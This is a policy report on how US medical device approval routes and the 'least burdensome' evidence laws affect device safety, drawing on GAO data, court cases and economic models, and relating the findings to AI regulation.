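# How the Burden of Proof Shaped Medical Device Safety, and What It Implies for AI Regulation

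## How medical devices reach the US market

Fifty years of medical device regulation in the United States provide evidence on whether products become less safe when the law requires less proof from their makers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which devices companies may sell. Congress decides how much proof the agency may ask for, and since 1997 it has told the FDA to ask for the least burdensome evidence sufficient for its decision. Lawmakers writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) must now also decide how much proof to require, and some AI systems are already medical devices. The FDA has authorised more than 1,200 of them (Kim, 2026, *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*), and 96 percent came through a route that dates from a time when medical devices were products such as catheters and leg braces.

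Medical devices include examination gloves, thermometers, insulin pumps, pacemakers and diagnostic software. The *CDRH Annual Report 2025*, from the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health, reports a total of 264,670 devices and 25,530 registered manufacturing firms. No single standard of proof would suit all these devices, and Congress has never tried to set one.

### The 1976 Amendments and the three classes

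Before 1976, companies could sell most devices without asking the FDA first. Congress ended that with the Medical Device Amendments, which became law on May 28, 1976. The Amendments directed the FDA to sort every type of device then on the market into three classes. *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the FDA's guidance for reviewers and companies, explains that a device's class depends on how much control it needs for "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective.

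Class I devices carry the lowest risk and need only general controls, which require the maker to register with the FDA, list its products, label them truthfully and follow good manufacturing practice. Class II devices need more than general controls, and the FDA knows enough about each type to write special controls for it, such as performance standards, patient registries or postmarket surveillance (collecting evidence of harm or failure after a product is on sale). A device belongs in class III if the FDA lacks the information to write adequate controls for it and the device either supports life, is very important for preventing impairment of health, or poses a potentially unreasonable risk of injury.

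These definitions depend as much on how well the FDA understands a device's risks as on how dangerous the device is. A fairly hazardous device can be in class II if the FDA thinks it understands the hazard well enough to write rules for it. A type of device not sold before 1976 automatically starts in class III, however harmless it looks, until its maker gives the FDA a reason to move it to a lower class.

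### Three routes and their traffic

Premarket approval (PMA) is the strictest route and the usual one for class III devices. The maker must use evidence about the device itself to show reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. The book chapter *Lifecycle Regulation and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* (2022) says that this evidence generally includes at least one prospective trial, and that AI devices must use the same routes as other medical devices.

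Most devices that the FDA reviews take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the statute. The maker notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it plans to start selling, and shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already lawfully on the market. Sales cannot begin until the FDA agrees. The FDA has exempted most class I devices from 510(k) by regulation. Some types of class III device that predate the Amendments may still use 510(k) until the FDA issues an order requiring PMAs.

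The De Novo route is for new devices of low or moderate risk that have no suitable predicate. The maker asks the FDA to place the device in class I or II, and must show that the controls for that class are enough. Originally, a maker could ask only after the FDA had rejected its 510(k) application, but since 2012 it has been able to ask directly. A device that succeeds can serve as a predicate, so a single De Novo decision may open the 510(k) route to later, similar devices.

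The FDA "clears" a 510(k), "approves" a PMA and "grants" a De Novo request (Pai 2021, *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*). Advertisements and news stories often call all three "FDA approved", which hides most of the differences between the routes that matter for this report.

Two useful counts show how much each route is used. Fitzgerald (2026), in *U.S. FDA Issues 2025 Annual Report on Medical Device Regulatory Activities*, searched the agency's databases for a consultancy to count authorisations in calendar 2025. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025* counts applications received between October 2024 and September 2025.

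| Route | Authorised in 2025 (Fitzgerald) | Received in fiscal 2025 (FDA) |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 3,238 | 4,151 |
| Original PMA | 41 | 90, including major supplements |
| De Novo | 27 | 69 |
| PMA supplement | 2,210 | 491, counting two types with review deadlines |

Excluding supplements, 510(k) clearances made up about 98 percent of the authorisations on these three routes. A PMA supplement is an application to change an approved device, and in 2025 there were 54 of them for every original PMA. Only one kind, the panel-track supplement, requires substantial clinical data by definition. A patient who receives a class III device today may well be getting a version that has changed through several supplements since the original trial.

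The 510(k) route is also faster. For applications from fiscal 2023, the FDA reports an average of 127 days to a decision on a 510(k), compared with 302 days for original PMAs and panel-track supplements as a group.

### The equivalence test, applied to a thermometer

In April 2024, the FDA cleared an electronic thermometer from the Chinese firm Zhuzhou Goldenhot Medical Technology, 87 days after receiving the application (FDA, 2024). The thermometer is a class II device that is held under the arm for about five minutes. The maker chose another company's digital thermometer, the QT001, as its predicate. The FDA's flowchart for comparing a device with its predicate has five decisions.

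Reviewers first check whether the predicate is legally eligible. A maker may choose a device that was on the market before May 28, 1976, one that the FDA has moved down from class III, or one that the FDA has already found substantially equivalent to another device. It may not choose one that the FDA has taken off the market or that a court has found adulterated or misbranded. The QT001 qualified because it had its own 510(k) clearance.

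The new device must also have the same intended use as the predicate. Both thermometers measure body temperature in people of all ages, at home or in a clinic. The QT001 also works in the mouth and the rectum, but omitting those sites does not change the new device's intended use. The FDA treats a changed indication (the disease, patient group or part of the body) as a new intended use only when it raises safety or effectiveness questions that a comparison with the predicate cannot answer. In one example from the FDA's guidance, a surgical tool had clearance for destroying heart tissue, and its maker wanted to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Treating the condition was a new intended use, so the maker needed a PMA.

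The third decision is whether the two devices have the same technological characteristics. If they do, the review ends with a clearance. Devices seldom match completely, and the thermometers did not. The new one stores twelve readings instead of one, runs on an adapter instead of a coin battery, and needs five minutes instead of three. It is also less accurate over part of its range; at a fever of 40 °C, the maker allows an error of 0.2 °C, compared with 0.1 °C for the QT001.

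Reviewers then ask whether the differences raise *different questions* of safety and effectiveness, which the FDA defines as significant concerns that did not apply to the predicate. For example, a laser that replaces a mechanical tool for dissecting embryos fails this test because its heat might harm the embryo, which was not a concern with the mechanical tool. The FDA rarely rejects a device at this step. Goldenhot addressed its differences in eight short notes and concluded in most of them that no new question arose.

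The last decision is whether the test methods are acceptable and whether the resulting data demonstrate equivalence. Goldenhot submitted laboratory tests for cell toxicity, skin irritation and sensitisation, along with tests of electrical safety, software and thermometer performance. It listed no clinical study. The two thermometers were judged equivalent in accuracy because both met the same two industry standards.

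A device can be "substantially equivalent" to its predicate without being as good. The new thermometer passed because it and its predicate meet the same standard, even though the new one is slower and, at some temperatures, less accurate. That seems sensible for an armpit thermometer, but the same five decisions also govern insulin pumps.

If a device fails 510(k) review because it has no valid predicate, has a new intended use, or raises a different question of safety, it stays in class III, and the maker must seek a PMA or, where the risk allows, a De Novo grant. If it fails only because the data were insufficient, the maker can submit a new 510(k) with better data.

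### Four parts of an evidentiary burden

An evidentiary burden is what a maker must prove to a regulator. It covers who must prove it, how strongly, with what data, and when. The PMA and 510(k) routes differ on all four, though less on some than people often assume.

On both routes, the maker bears the burden of proof, so the FDA can refuse a device without showing that it is dangerous. But a 510(k) applicant bears only part of that burden, because the FDA relies in part on its own earlier finding that the predicate was safe and effective. The weak point, according to Pai, is that the predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older device, without sufficient evidence of its own. In that case, the finding about the predicate rests on an earlier finding about another device, and it can take some work to find out whether anyone ever tested the first device in the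 chain.

A PMA applicant must make an independent case that the device is safe and effective, whereas a 510(k) applicant must show that the device is as safe and effective as its predicate. The FDA typically wants performance data, and very few 510(k) applications get by on a description alone, so Kim goes too far in describing the route as designed to eliminate requirements for safety and efficacy testing. Still, each of the five decisions concerns the predicate or the comparison with it, and none directly addresses whether the new device does its patients more good than harm.

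Clinical data for either a PMA or a 510(k) must be "valid scientific evidence", which FDA regulations define broadly. This ranges from well-controlled investigations to well-documented case histories and significant human experience with a marketed device, but excludes isolated case reports and unsubstantiated opinion. A PMA normally relies on a pivotal study, the main clinical study behind an approval. For a 510(k), reviewers start with a description of the device, then consider bench tests, animal studies and clinical data in that order, stopping when the evidence is sufficient. In 2014 the FDA's main device review office was asking for clinical data in fewer than 10 percent of 510(k) applications.

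Missing clinical data is a concern for devices whose failures show up only inside a patient, over years, but it is not a defect in itself. When the FDA (2026) cleared a brand of nitrile examination gloves in June 2026, the manufacturer had written "Not Applicable" under clinical testing. Filling gloves with water and checking for leaks gives better evidence about them than most clinical trials would.

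Both routes require proof before sale and impose duties afterwards. The maker must report adverse events, keep up its quality system, and go back to the FDA before making certain changes. The FDA can also defer some of the burden of proof until after sale. Kim cites a 2015 guidance on PMA devices in which the agency favoured using postmarket controls to reduce premarket data collection where appropriate. If nobody collects the later data, such a shift reduces the total burden rather than just postponing it.

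### Recalls and adverse event reports

When a device on the market turns out to be faulty or to break FDA rules, the usual remedy is a recall. The word suggests trucks collecting boxes, but a recall can also be a repair, a software update or a new set of instructions while the device stays in use. Makers start nearly all recalls themselves. The FDA has the power to order one and rarely uses it. What the agency does in every case is assign a class:

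- A Class I recall means a reasonable chance of serious harm or death.
- A Class II recall means that harm would probably be temporary or reversible, or that serious harm is a remote possibility.
- A Class III recall means that harm is unlikely.

Recall classes are numbered in the opposite order to device classes. A class I device, such as an examination glove, carries the lowest risk, while a Class I recall is the most serious kind. Device classes rate a type of product in advance, and recall classes rate a particular fault after it occurs. Insulin pumps, for example, are class II devices, and Pai found eight Class I recalls of them.

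Many of the warnings that lead to recalls pass through MAUDE, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database, where the FDA publishes reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions. Makers, importers and hospitals must report certain events, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. Pai counted 611,769 reports of device problems and 414,024 of patient problems since 2006 for 60 insulin pumps, using an FDA database that draws on MAUDE reports.

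Those figures are hard to interpret. MAUDE does not record how many pumps are in use or for how long, so nobody can calculate a rate from the counts. A report does not establish that the device caused the event, one event may produce several reports, and many events produce none. A rise in reports might mean that the product got worse, that more people are using it, or that hospitals are reporting more diligently. The reports are useful for spotting problems that deserve investigation, but they are a poor basis for comparing the safety of two devices or two regulatory routes.

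### Safety and assurance

Recalls and adverse event reports are evidence about safety, meaning the harm that devices actually do. Assurance, by contrast, is justified confidence, based on evidence that others can check, that a system is acceptably safe for its use. The device statute's "reasonable assurance" is one legal threshold for assurance. The same concept applies to aircraft, reactors and AI systems.

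A device's actual safety can differ from the assurance its evidence provides. An implant that was never tested in a trial may harm nobody for twenty years, because its engineers were good or its patients were lucky, but no one could have known that beforehand. Even an implant with excellent trial results can injure people after a bad production run. A law that requires less proof could therefore weaken assurance without increasing injuries, at least for a while, so a flat injury count would not show that the missing proof was unnecessary.

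## What the "least burdensome" laws require of the regulator

In 1997, 2012 and 2016, Congress limited the information the FDA may ask device makers for, but each time it left the approval standard unchanged. It has never passed a law allowing device makers to prove less. The exact terms of the device laws matter because US policymakers who want "minimally burdensome" rules for AI are using similar language.

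### Two clauses from 1997

The FDA Modernization Act of 1997 added one clause on PMAs and one on 510(k)s. Both are now in the U.S. Code section *Classification of devices intended for human use*, and they differ more than their shared phrase, "least burdensome," suggests.

The PMA clause applies when a maker, before applying for approval, sends the FDA a written description of its device and asks for a meeting about the evidence it will need. Within 30 days of that meeting, the FDA must specify what type of evidence would show that the device is effective. It may list clinical data only if it has determined that they are necessary. It must also consult the applicant and consider the "least burdensome appropriate means" of showing effectiveness with a fair chance of leading to approval. The FDA is then bound by its answer, unless that could be contrary to the public health. The clause covers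 evidence of effectiveness, not safety. It also requires the FDA only to *consider* the least burdensome means, so an official can do so in good faith and still reject it.

The 510(k) clause applies when a new device differs technologically from its predicate, as Goldenhot's slower thermometer did. The FDA "shall only request information that is necessary" to decide whether the devices are equivalent. It must consider the least burdensome means of showing equivalence and "request information accordingly". This bans unnecessary requests outright, so the FDA faces the stricter limit on requesting evidence in the route that already required less of it.

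The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in its 2017 report *FDA Medical Device Reviews* (GAO-18-140) that the "least burdensome" clauses did not lower the statutory criteria for either route.

### What Congress added in 2012 and 2016

The 1997 clauses left "necessary" undefined, so a careful reviewer could consider a great deal of information necessary. In the 2012 FDA Safety and Innovation Act, Congress defined the word for both routes as the "minimum required information" that would support the decision. Under the statute, these clauses also do not change the criteria for approving a PMA or the standard for substantial equivalence.

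The information can shrink while the standard stays the same. Often this is harmless because the missing information had no bearing on the decision. But "reasonable assurance" has no number attached to it, so different amounts of evidence can satisfy it. Suppose a trial follows 300 patients with an implant and none has a particular serious complication. By a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of patients), the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the trial followed only 100 patients and none had the complication, the rate could be as high as 3 percent. If officials would accept either result as reasonable assurance, the minimum is 100 patients, and the FDA would approve the implant under the same standard while knowing less about it.

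The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 extended the principle to the FDA's requests for more information during PMA review. When making such a request, the agency must consider the least burdensome appropriate means of demonstrating safety as well as effectiveness, and what role postmarket information could play. When it refuses a PMA or makes another significant decision, it must briefly state how it applied the least burdensome requirements.

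The same Act required the FDA to train every employee who reviews applications, and their supervisors, in those requirements. It gave the FDA's ombudsman 18 months to audit the training and to interview device industry representatives about their experience of reviews, but did not require interviews with patients or doctors.

Zalewski, Griffin and Woollett (2025), in *Least Burdensome*, counted fourteen uses of the phrase in the device statutes, but the maker must still make the case for its device under the same legal test as before. The laws changed what data the FDA may request and when the maker must supply them. Moneer and Rathi (2026), in *Medical Device Regulation*, argue that the 1997 Act "effectively prioritizes regulatory efficiency over scientific certainty". That fairly describes how the "least burdensome" instruction would settle a doubtful case, but whether reviewers actually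 settled such cases that way depends partly on what the FDA told them.

### How the FDA defined the phrase

Congress defined "necessary" but never "least burdensome", so the FDA wrote its own definition and changed it more than once. In March 2000, the FDA and an industry task force published a draft that defined the term as a successful way of addressing a premarket issue with "the smallest investment of time, effort, and resources". The final guidance of October 2002, as quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, replaced "smallest" with "most appropriate", which gave reviewers a good deal of discretion.

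The FDA regained most of its discretion with *The Least Burdensome Provisions* (2019), which replaced its 2002 guidance. Least burdensome now means the "minimum amount of information necessary to adequately address" a relevant regulatory question, obtained in the most efficient manner and at the right time. The FDA summarizes this as "need to know versus nice to know".

To keep the information it requires to a minimum, the FDA encourages reviewers to accept existing or non-clinical data where these are sufficient. It relied extensively on published literature when it granted a De Novo request for a consumer genetic test that assesses the risk of Parkinson's disease and late-onset Alzheimer's. It also relied partly on computer modelling when it approved labelling that allows MRI scans for patients with certain pacemakers.

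The "most efficient manner" applies to the trials that are still required. A maker may be able to compare its patients with earlier ones, or with a fixed target drawn from earlier data, instead of recruiting a control group. The FDA used control data from five approved PMAs to set such a target for devices that destroy the lining of the womb to treat heavy bleeding. A company with a new device of this kind can run a trial in which every patient receives it. Such trials are smaller and cheaper, and for a well-understood treatment the results may be almost as certain, provided that the new patients resemble the earlier ones.

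The "right time" may be after the device goes on sale. The FDA favoured this for PMA devices in 2015, and the 2019 guidance extends that preference to all devices. RAPS reported that the agency reviewed 200 categories of PMA device to find candidates for this shift.

The 2019 guidance also applies the least burdensome principle more broadly than the statute does. Congress limited the FDA's requests for premarket evidence, but the FDA's policy is to apply the principle to all device regulation, including adverse event reports and the studies it requires after approval. Postmarket data are supposed to make up for lighter evidence before sale, but the FDA now intends to keep those data to a minimum too.

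### A request that fails and one that passes

Since 2000, the FDA has recommended that reviewers write each request for more information in four parts, a format its staff call "four-part harmony". As GAO describes it, the reviewer identifies the issue, explains why the information already submitted does not settle it, shows how the issue bears on the legal decision, and then asks for what is needed, suggesting alternatives where possible.

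A hypothetical company sells vascular catheters, the thin tubes that doctors thread through blood vessels, and wants 510(k) clearance for a version with a stiffer tip. It makes the new tip from the same material, and by the same process, as another of its vascular devices, and it has submitted that device's toxicity and irritation test results. The details follow cases in the 2019 guidance.

One reviewer asks the company to repeat all the toxicity and irritation tests on the new catheter. This request fails because the earlier results already show whether the material harms tissue, so the reviewer would have nothing to write in the second part of the letter. The FDA gives changed catheter tips as a common example of when a manufacturer may rely on previous tests.

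Another reviewer makes a request that meets the "least burdensome" standard. The reviewer writes in the letter that the stiffer tip may not follow tight bends in a vessel, and that the company's data cover the tip's material but not its stiffness. This concern bears directly on equivalence, the reviewer explains, because a tip that cannot follow the vessel might be less safe than the predicate's. The reviewer then asks for a bench test in a model of winding vessels, but offers to consider an engineering analysis instead.

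Suppose a reviewer wants a study of 100 patients because a stiffer catheter might injure people in some way that nobody has foreseen. That request would almost certainly fail. The FDA expects reviewers to ask for clinical data only after finding that descriptions, bench tests and animal studies are not enough, and to say what question the clinical data would answer. This works well when engineers understand how a device can fail, but badly when the failure is unforeseen, because a reviewer cannot identify an issue that nobody has thought of.

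### Whether reviewers asked for less

Jeffrey Gibbs is a lawyer at Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, a firm that has pressed the FDA to apply the principle more faithfully. In *Least Burdensome*, Gibbs (2018) wrote that the first law, the 1997 Act, brought "little change in behavior" and that the second, the 2012 Act, had "the same outcome". According to RAPS, the firm complained to the FDA that reviewers called data insufficient without explaining why. It found this particularly troubling when a company had supplied the same type or amount of data as the predicate's maker. If that objection became a rule, the evidence behind an old device would limit how much evidence the FDA could require for every device that followed it.

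FDA's leaders gave a much more positive account. Scott Gottlieb, then FDA commissioner, and Jeffrey Shuren, who ran its device centre, wrote in *New Steps to Facilitate Beneficial Medical Device Innovation* (2018) that the concept had become "increasingly integrated into FDA's culture and operations". They credited the principle with shorter reviews and better applications, and noted that the agency had approved 91 innovative devices in 2016, compared with 24 in 2009. Both sides had an interest in the answer, so the numbers GAO collected are more useful than either statement.

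GAO counted the formal letters in which the FDA asked applicants for more information. One application can lead to several letters, so the figures can exceed 100.

| Fiscal year | Letters per 100 510(k) applications | Letters per 100 original PMA applications |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 61 | 54 |
| 2005 | 86 | 68 |
| 2008 | 135 | 113 |
| 2010 | 174 | 105 |
| 2012 | 155 | 88 |
| 2013 | 88 | 86 |
| 2016 | 88 | 67 |

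Congress told the FDA in 1997 to ask only for necessary information, yet the rate of letters requesting more information on 510(k) applications nearly tripled between fiscal 2001 and fiscal 2010. From November 2000, the FDA included a standard statement in each letter that it had considered the least burdensome approach. GAO read a sample of 73 letters and found that this statement disappeared in 2010. The rate of letters began to fall soon afterwards, which suggests that the statement had not restrained the FDA's requests.

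The drop between 2012 and 2013 followed the new definition of "necessary", but FDA officials gave GAO other reasons for it. Under an agreement with industry on user fees, the agency had started to reject incomplete applications before reviewing them and to settle more questions informally. A reviewer who asks by telephone or email sends no letter, so part of the drop may only reflect reviewers asking for the same information in other ways.

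Formal objections were rare. Companies filed 63 internal appeals against significant decisions between 2013 and 2016, and 33 of them raised a least burdensome issue. The FDA agreed at least partly in 11 of those. In one 510(k) case, the official who heard the appeal found the company's data insufficient but some of the reviewer's requests unwarranted, and reopened the file. Industry representatives told GAO that companies often comply with requests they think excessive, because they will need the FDA's goodwill for the next device.

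For many years, the FDA also provided little training on least burdensome principles. It ran a dedicated course from 1997 to 1999 and then not again until 2017, after the Cures Act had made training compulsory. *Least Burdensome Training Audit*, the FDA's 2018 report to Congress, states that all 1,415 reviewers and supervisors had completed the new training. The FDA had also surveyed staff at its device centre and received the results of an industry survey with 224 respondents. The questions differed slightly, as staff rated how consistently they or their teams *used* the principles, while industry rated how often the FDA *considered* them.

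| Who answered | About whom | Always | Frequently | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers and supervisors | Themselves | 75% | 25% | 1% |
| Supervisors | Their teams | 41% | 53% | 6% |
| Industry respondents | The FDA | 4% | 33% | 63% |

People tend to rate themselves generously, and applicants tend to think that they have already sent enough. The industry survey also took place only two months after the training began. The FDA got a more telling answer when it asked supervisors about the number of deficiencies, its term for individual requests for more information. Just over half saw no change, 38 percent saw a decrease, and 9 percent saw an increase. The FDA acknowledged that it had too little data to confirm any trend.

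Review times give Gottlieb and Shuren some support, but only for PMAs. According to official figures that Zalewski and colleagues cite, the average time to a PMA decision fell from 350 days for fiscal 2013 applications to 272 days for fiscal 2018 applications. The average for 510(k)s, which make up most of the work and come under the stricter clause, fell only from 124 days to 123.

The evidence for the years up to 2012 favours Gibbs. After 2016, the FDA clearly did more to teach and document the principle, and reviewers filling in its standard 510(k) template now sign a statement that their requests are the minimum required. There is still only weak evidence that reviewers ask for less than they used to.

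### Why nobody has isolated the effect

In its 2002 guidance, the FDA said it was developing tools to assess how well it applied the least burdensome principle, and needed more tools to judge whether the principle sped up new technology. Fifteen years later, GAO found that the FDA had no performance measures for this. FDA officials replied that such a general principle is hard to measure. GAO recommended that the agency develop and use such measures, and the FDA's parent department agreed.

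GAO later closed the recommendation as implemented, largely because the FDA had introduced a "least burdensome flag". A company can raise the flag when it thinks a reviewer has asked for too much, and the FDA aims to review it within 21 days. The agency counts the flags and checks whether it met the deadline. That is a reasonable way to track complaints, but it can't detect when a reviewer asks for too little, because a company has no reason to raise a flag then. GAO was also concerned that the FDA might be requesting information unnecessarily, and did not examine whether devices had become more or less safe.

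No published study isolates the effect of the least burdensome clauses on the evidence behind devices or on their safety. A researcher would need to compare devices under the clauses with similar devices outside them, before and after the law changed. The 1997 clauses covered both main routes to market at once, which left no comparison group. Drugs are outside the clauses but make a poor comparison, because they fail in different ways from devices and the FDA has said it is committed to avoiding unnecessary burden for all medical products.

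Comparing devices before and after each law does not work either, because too much else changed. In 2002, as Moneer and Rathi note, Congress let the FDA collect fees from device makers in exchange for commitments on review times, and successive renewals have tightened those times. The effect of the 2012 Act is even harder to separate from other changes, because the Act both defined "necessary" and renewed the user fees, and the FDA attributes the fall in letters to changes that came with the renewal. Even a perfect comparison of letters would miss the most important cases, since a request that a reviewer decided not to make leaves no record.

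Reclassification offers a better chance of an answer, because the FDA moves one type of device to a lower class and leaves others where they were, which allows a comparison. Neither a rise in recalls after 1997 nor a flat trend would show whether the clauses made devices less safe. If Gibbs is right about the early years, the clauses cannot explain much of whatever was wrong with device evidence before 2012, whereas the equivalence test had been in force since 1976.

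### When an injured patient can sue

How heavily the FDA reviews a device also affects lawsuits over its failure. The 1976 Amendments barred states from imposing device safety or effectiveness requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Injury lawsuits usually rest on state law, and a verdict that a design was unsafe effectively requires the maker to change it. Device makers therefore argued that federal review blocked such suits. The Supreme Court ruled differently on the two review routes.

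*Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) concerned a pacemaker that Lora Lohr received in 1987. It failed three years later, allegedly because of a defect in the wire connecting it to her heart, and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the wire through 510(k) in 1982. The Court let her suit go ahead. It reasoned that the FDA had only found the device equivalent to an older one and had not required any particular design, so state law had no specific federal requirement to contradict. The Court also noted that the FDA spent roughly 20 hours on an average 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 hours on a PMA.

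*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) involved a device with a PMA, a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery in 1996 after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure stated on its label. Riegel survived after emergency bypass surgery and sued. The Court held, eight to one, that federal law blocked the claims. The FDA had examined and approved this particular device, and the maker could not then change the design or label in ways that affected safety without the agency's permission. A jury that found the design or label inadequate would be imposing a different requirement. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop states from running their own approval systems for devices, not to take away patients' right to sue.

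Lawsuits can therefore provide some check on devices that received the lighter review, while PMA devices are largely shielded from them. The Court based that shield on the PMA route, and its reasoning does not make the protection depend on how much evidence the FDA requested. If the agency approves a PMA on the minimum information and defers the rest until after the device is on sale, the maker gets the same protection as it would after a large trial. Patients can still sue when a maker has broken the FDA's requirements and state law provides a remedy. But if the maker followed the approved design and that design was poor, an injured patient generally has no claim against the maker.

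## What models of approval predict when less proof is required

Whether asking makers for less proof leads to more injuries depends on which devices the missing tests would have stopped, and on what makers do once they no longer have to run those tests. Economists have modelled both, mostly with drugs in mind, but several of their predictions also apply to devices.

### Two kinds of mistake

A regulator can err by letting a harmful product onto the market or by keeping a good one off it. A more demanding test usually stops more harmful products, but it also blocks more good ones, because a good product can do badly in a trial by chance.

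In an invented example, makers submit 1,000 devices, of which 50 are harmful. The regulator can require a full clinical trial, which stops 80 percent of the harmful devices and 10 percent of the good ones. It can instead accept a bench test, which stops 40 percent of the harmful devices and 2 percent of the good ones.

| | Full trial | Bench test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful devices on sale | 10 | 30 |
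| Good devices on sale | 855 | 931 |
| Good devices blocked | 95 | 19 |
| Harmful share of devices on sale | 1.2% | 3.1% |

The bench test puts 20 more harmful devices on sale and prevents the loss of 76 good ones. It is the better choice only if a harmful device on sale does less than 3.8 times as much harm (76 divided by 20) as losing a good one.

Suppose the devices are heart valves, and surgeons already have valves that work well. Patients lose little if a good new valve never reaches them, but a harmful one may kill them, so the regulator should require the trial. If the devices instead treat a fatal condition with no other treatment, blocking a good one also leads to deaths. The bench test might then be the better choice, even though the devices are just as dangerous.

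The case for requiring a trial also depends on how many of the candidate devices are harmful. If only 5 in 1,000 were harmful, the trial would stop just 2 more of them than the bench test and would block about 80 more good devices. To justify the trial, approving a harmful device would have to do about 40 times as much harm as blocking a good one. This is a reasonable argument for lighter review of familiar devices, as long as the regulator knows that the number is 5 and not 50. Regulators learn this number mainly from trials or from injuries after sale.

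### How makers respond to the approval threshold

In the example, the same 1,000 devices are submitted to the regulator whichever test it chooses. In practice, manufacturers decide whether to test a product and when to give up on it. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models those decisions. In the model, a company pays for research on a product that is either good or bad, and everyone sees the results as they come in. Each result raises or lowers the estimated probability that the product is good. The company applies for approval once that probability is high enough for the regulator to grant it, and abandons the product if the probability falls too low to justify paying for more research.

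If the approval threshold is higher, a company needs more favourable evidence. It also gives up on doubtful products sooner, because approval would take more research, which is expensive. Lowering the threshold lets more bad products reach the market, but it also leads companies to persist with some good products whose early results were poor.

A company in this model stops its research as soon as it reaches the threshold. If the regulator approves a product once the probability that it is good reaches 95 percent, about one in 20 of the products that needed research to reach that threshold will be bad.

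The lowest threshold a regulator could sensibly accept is the probability that a product is good at which its expected benefit equals its expected harm. If a bad product does four times as much harm as a good one does good, that threshold is 80 percent. Suppose there are 80 of these products, half of them good, and research is free and instant. Companies that need to reach only the 80 percent threshold can win approval for 50 products, the 40 good ones and 10 bad ones. The harm from the 10 cancels the benefit from the 40, so patients are on average no better off than if none had been sold.

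Henry and Ottaviani also compared ways of organising the process. A regulator that can always ask for more research will set the highest threshold, because it benefits from the research without paying for it. Companies expect this and give up early. If the regulator commits in advance to a somewhat lower threshold, companies do more research on doubtful products, and both sides are better off. The model therefore supports Congress's 1997 clause on PMAs, which works in a similar way by generally binding the FDA to the type of evidence it specified after an early meeting. Sending a company one letter after another asking for more information is closer to the open-ended arrangement.

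The model also gives a reason to lower the threshold further. If research were free and delay did no harm, a regulator that committed in advance would make neither kind of mistake. But Henry and Ottaviani found that when research is expensive enough, society does better with the lowest threshold, where the company makes a single take-it-or-leave-it application.

That conclusion depends on assumptions that don't all suit devices. The model counts company profits as part of social welfare, equally with benefits to patients. It assumes everyone can see the research, so a company cannot hide a bad result. It treats approval as final, which is more accurate for an implant than for a thermometer that the maker can recall. Its basic version also leaves out lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation, because the company earns the same from approval whether its product is good or bad.

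### Lost innovation and gained confidence

The classic evidence that strict approval keeps new treatments from patients comes from drugs. In 1962, after thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects abroad, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug works before selling it. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that this law cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16. Mulligan (2021) reports in *Peltzman Revisited* that new drugs in the United States also fell by 54 percent relative to Britain, so a worldwide slowdown in discovery probably does not explain the drop.

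Peltzman found little sign that the 25 drugs lost each year were the useless ones. Drugs that the American Medical Association rated ineffective took a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before it, and new drugs as a group held their sales no better than they had before. Peltzman concluded that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions. The loss came from drugs that never reached the US market, and a count of rejected applications would miss any that companies abandoned before applying. Mulligan adds that patients waiting for an approved product may turn to unproven remedies outside the FDA's control, which can also be harmful.

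The 1962 law added proof of effectiveness to a system that had required safety data since 1938. Peltzman's estimate is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a regulator required less proof of safety. Sales are also a rough measure of whether a drug works, since doctors can keep prescribing one that doesn't.

Strict approval may also increase demand. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009) explore this possibility in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*. In their model, neither the company nor the regulator knows exactly how good a product is, but the regulator insists on higher quality than the company would. The company can run up to two public experiments before it applies. Because the regulator can refuse, the company experiments more than it otherwise would, and users start out knowing more about the products on sale.

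Those users try one product at a time and switch when another looks better. They switch to a better product sooner if they are less uncertain about it beforehand. By reducing this uncertainty, approval can increase the use of good products even if it makes none of them safer. Carpenter and colleagues therefore argue that cost-benefit studies are biased if they count only the safety benefits of regulation, citing a 1974 work by Peltzman as an example.

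But they left out many of the drawbacks of approval, so their model cannot show that the gain in confidence outweighs the loss of new products. It also assumes that users see the test results and trust the regulator. A PMA trial might meet those conditions. A 510(k) clearance without clinical data gives doctors much less information, so their model would predict slower adoption of a new device. But if patients believe that "FDA approved" means the same thing whichever route a device took, demand could hold up even when the device has less evidence behind it.

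### When lawsuits can do the work of review

A maker that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to test its product even if no regulator requires it. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argues in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) that four factors determine whether the threat of lawsuits is enough or regulation is needed: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

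The mathematics is in Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. A firm spends an amount *x* on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, *p(x)*. If an accident would do harm *h*, the best amount for society is the one that minimises the total cost of care and expected harm:

*x + p(x) × h*

A firm that faces only the threat of lawsuits minimises its own cost instead:

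*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

Here *q* is the probability that victims sue, and *y* is the value of the firm's assets. A firm that is sued pays *min(h, y)*, the smaller of *h* and *y*, because it cannot pay more than it owns. If victims always sue and the firm can always pay, the two formulas are the same, and the firm takes the right amount of care without regulation.

Suppose a faulty device would do $50 million of harm and victims have an even chance of bringing a successful suit. An extra test costs $1 million and cuts the probability of a fault from 10 to 5 percent. The test is worth running, because it prevents $2.5 million of expected harm. A large maker runs it, because doing so saves $1.25 million in expected damages. A start-up with $5 million in assets can't pay more than that in damages, so the test would save it only $125,000 and it skips the test.

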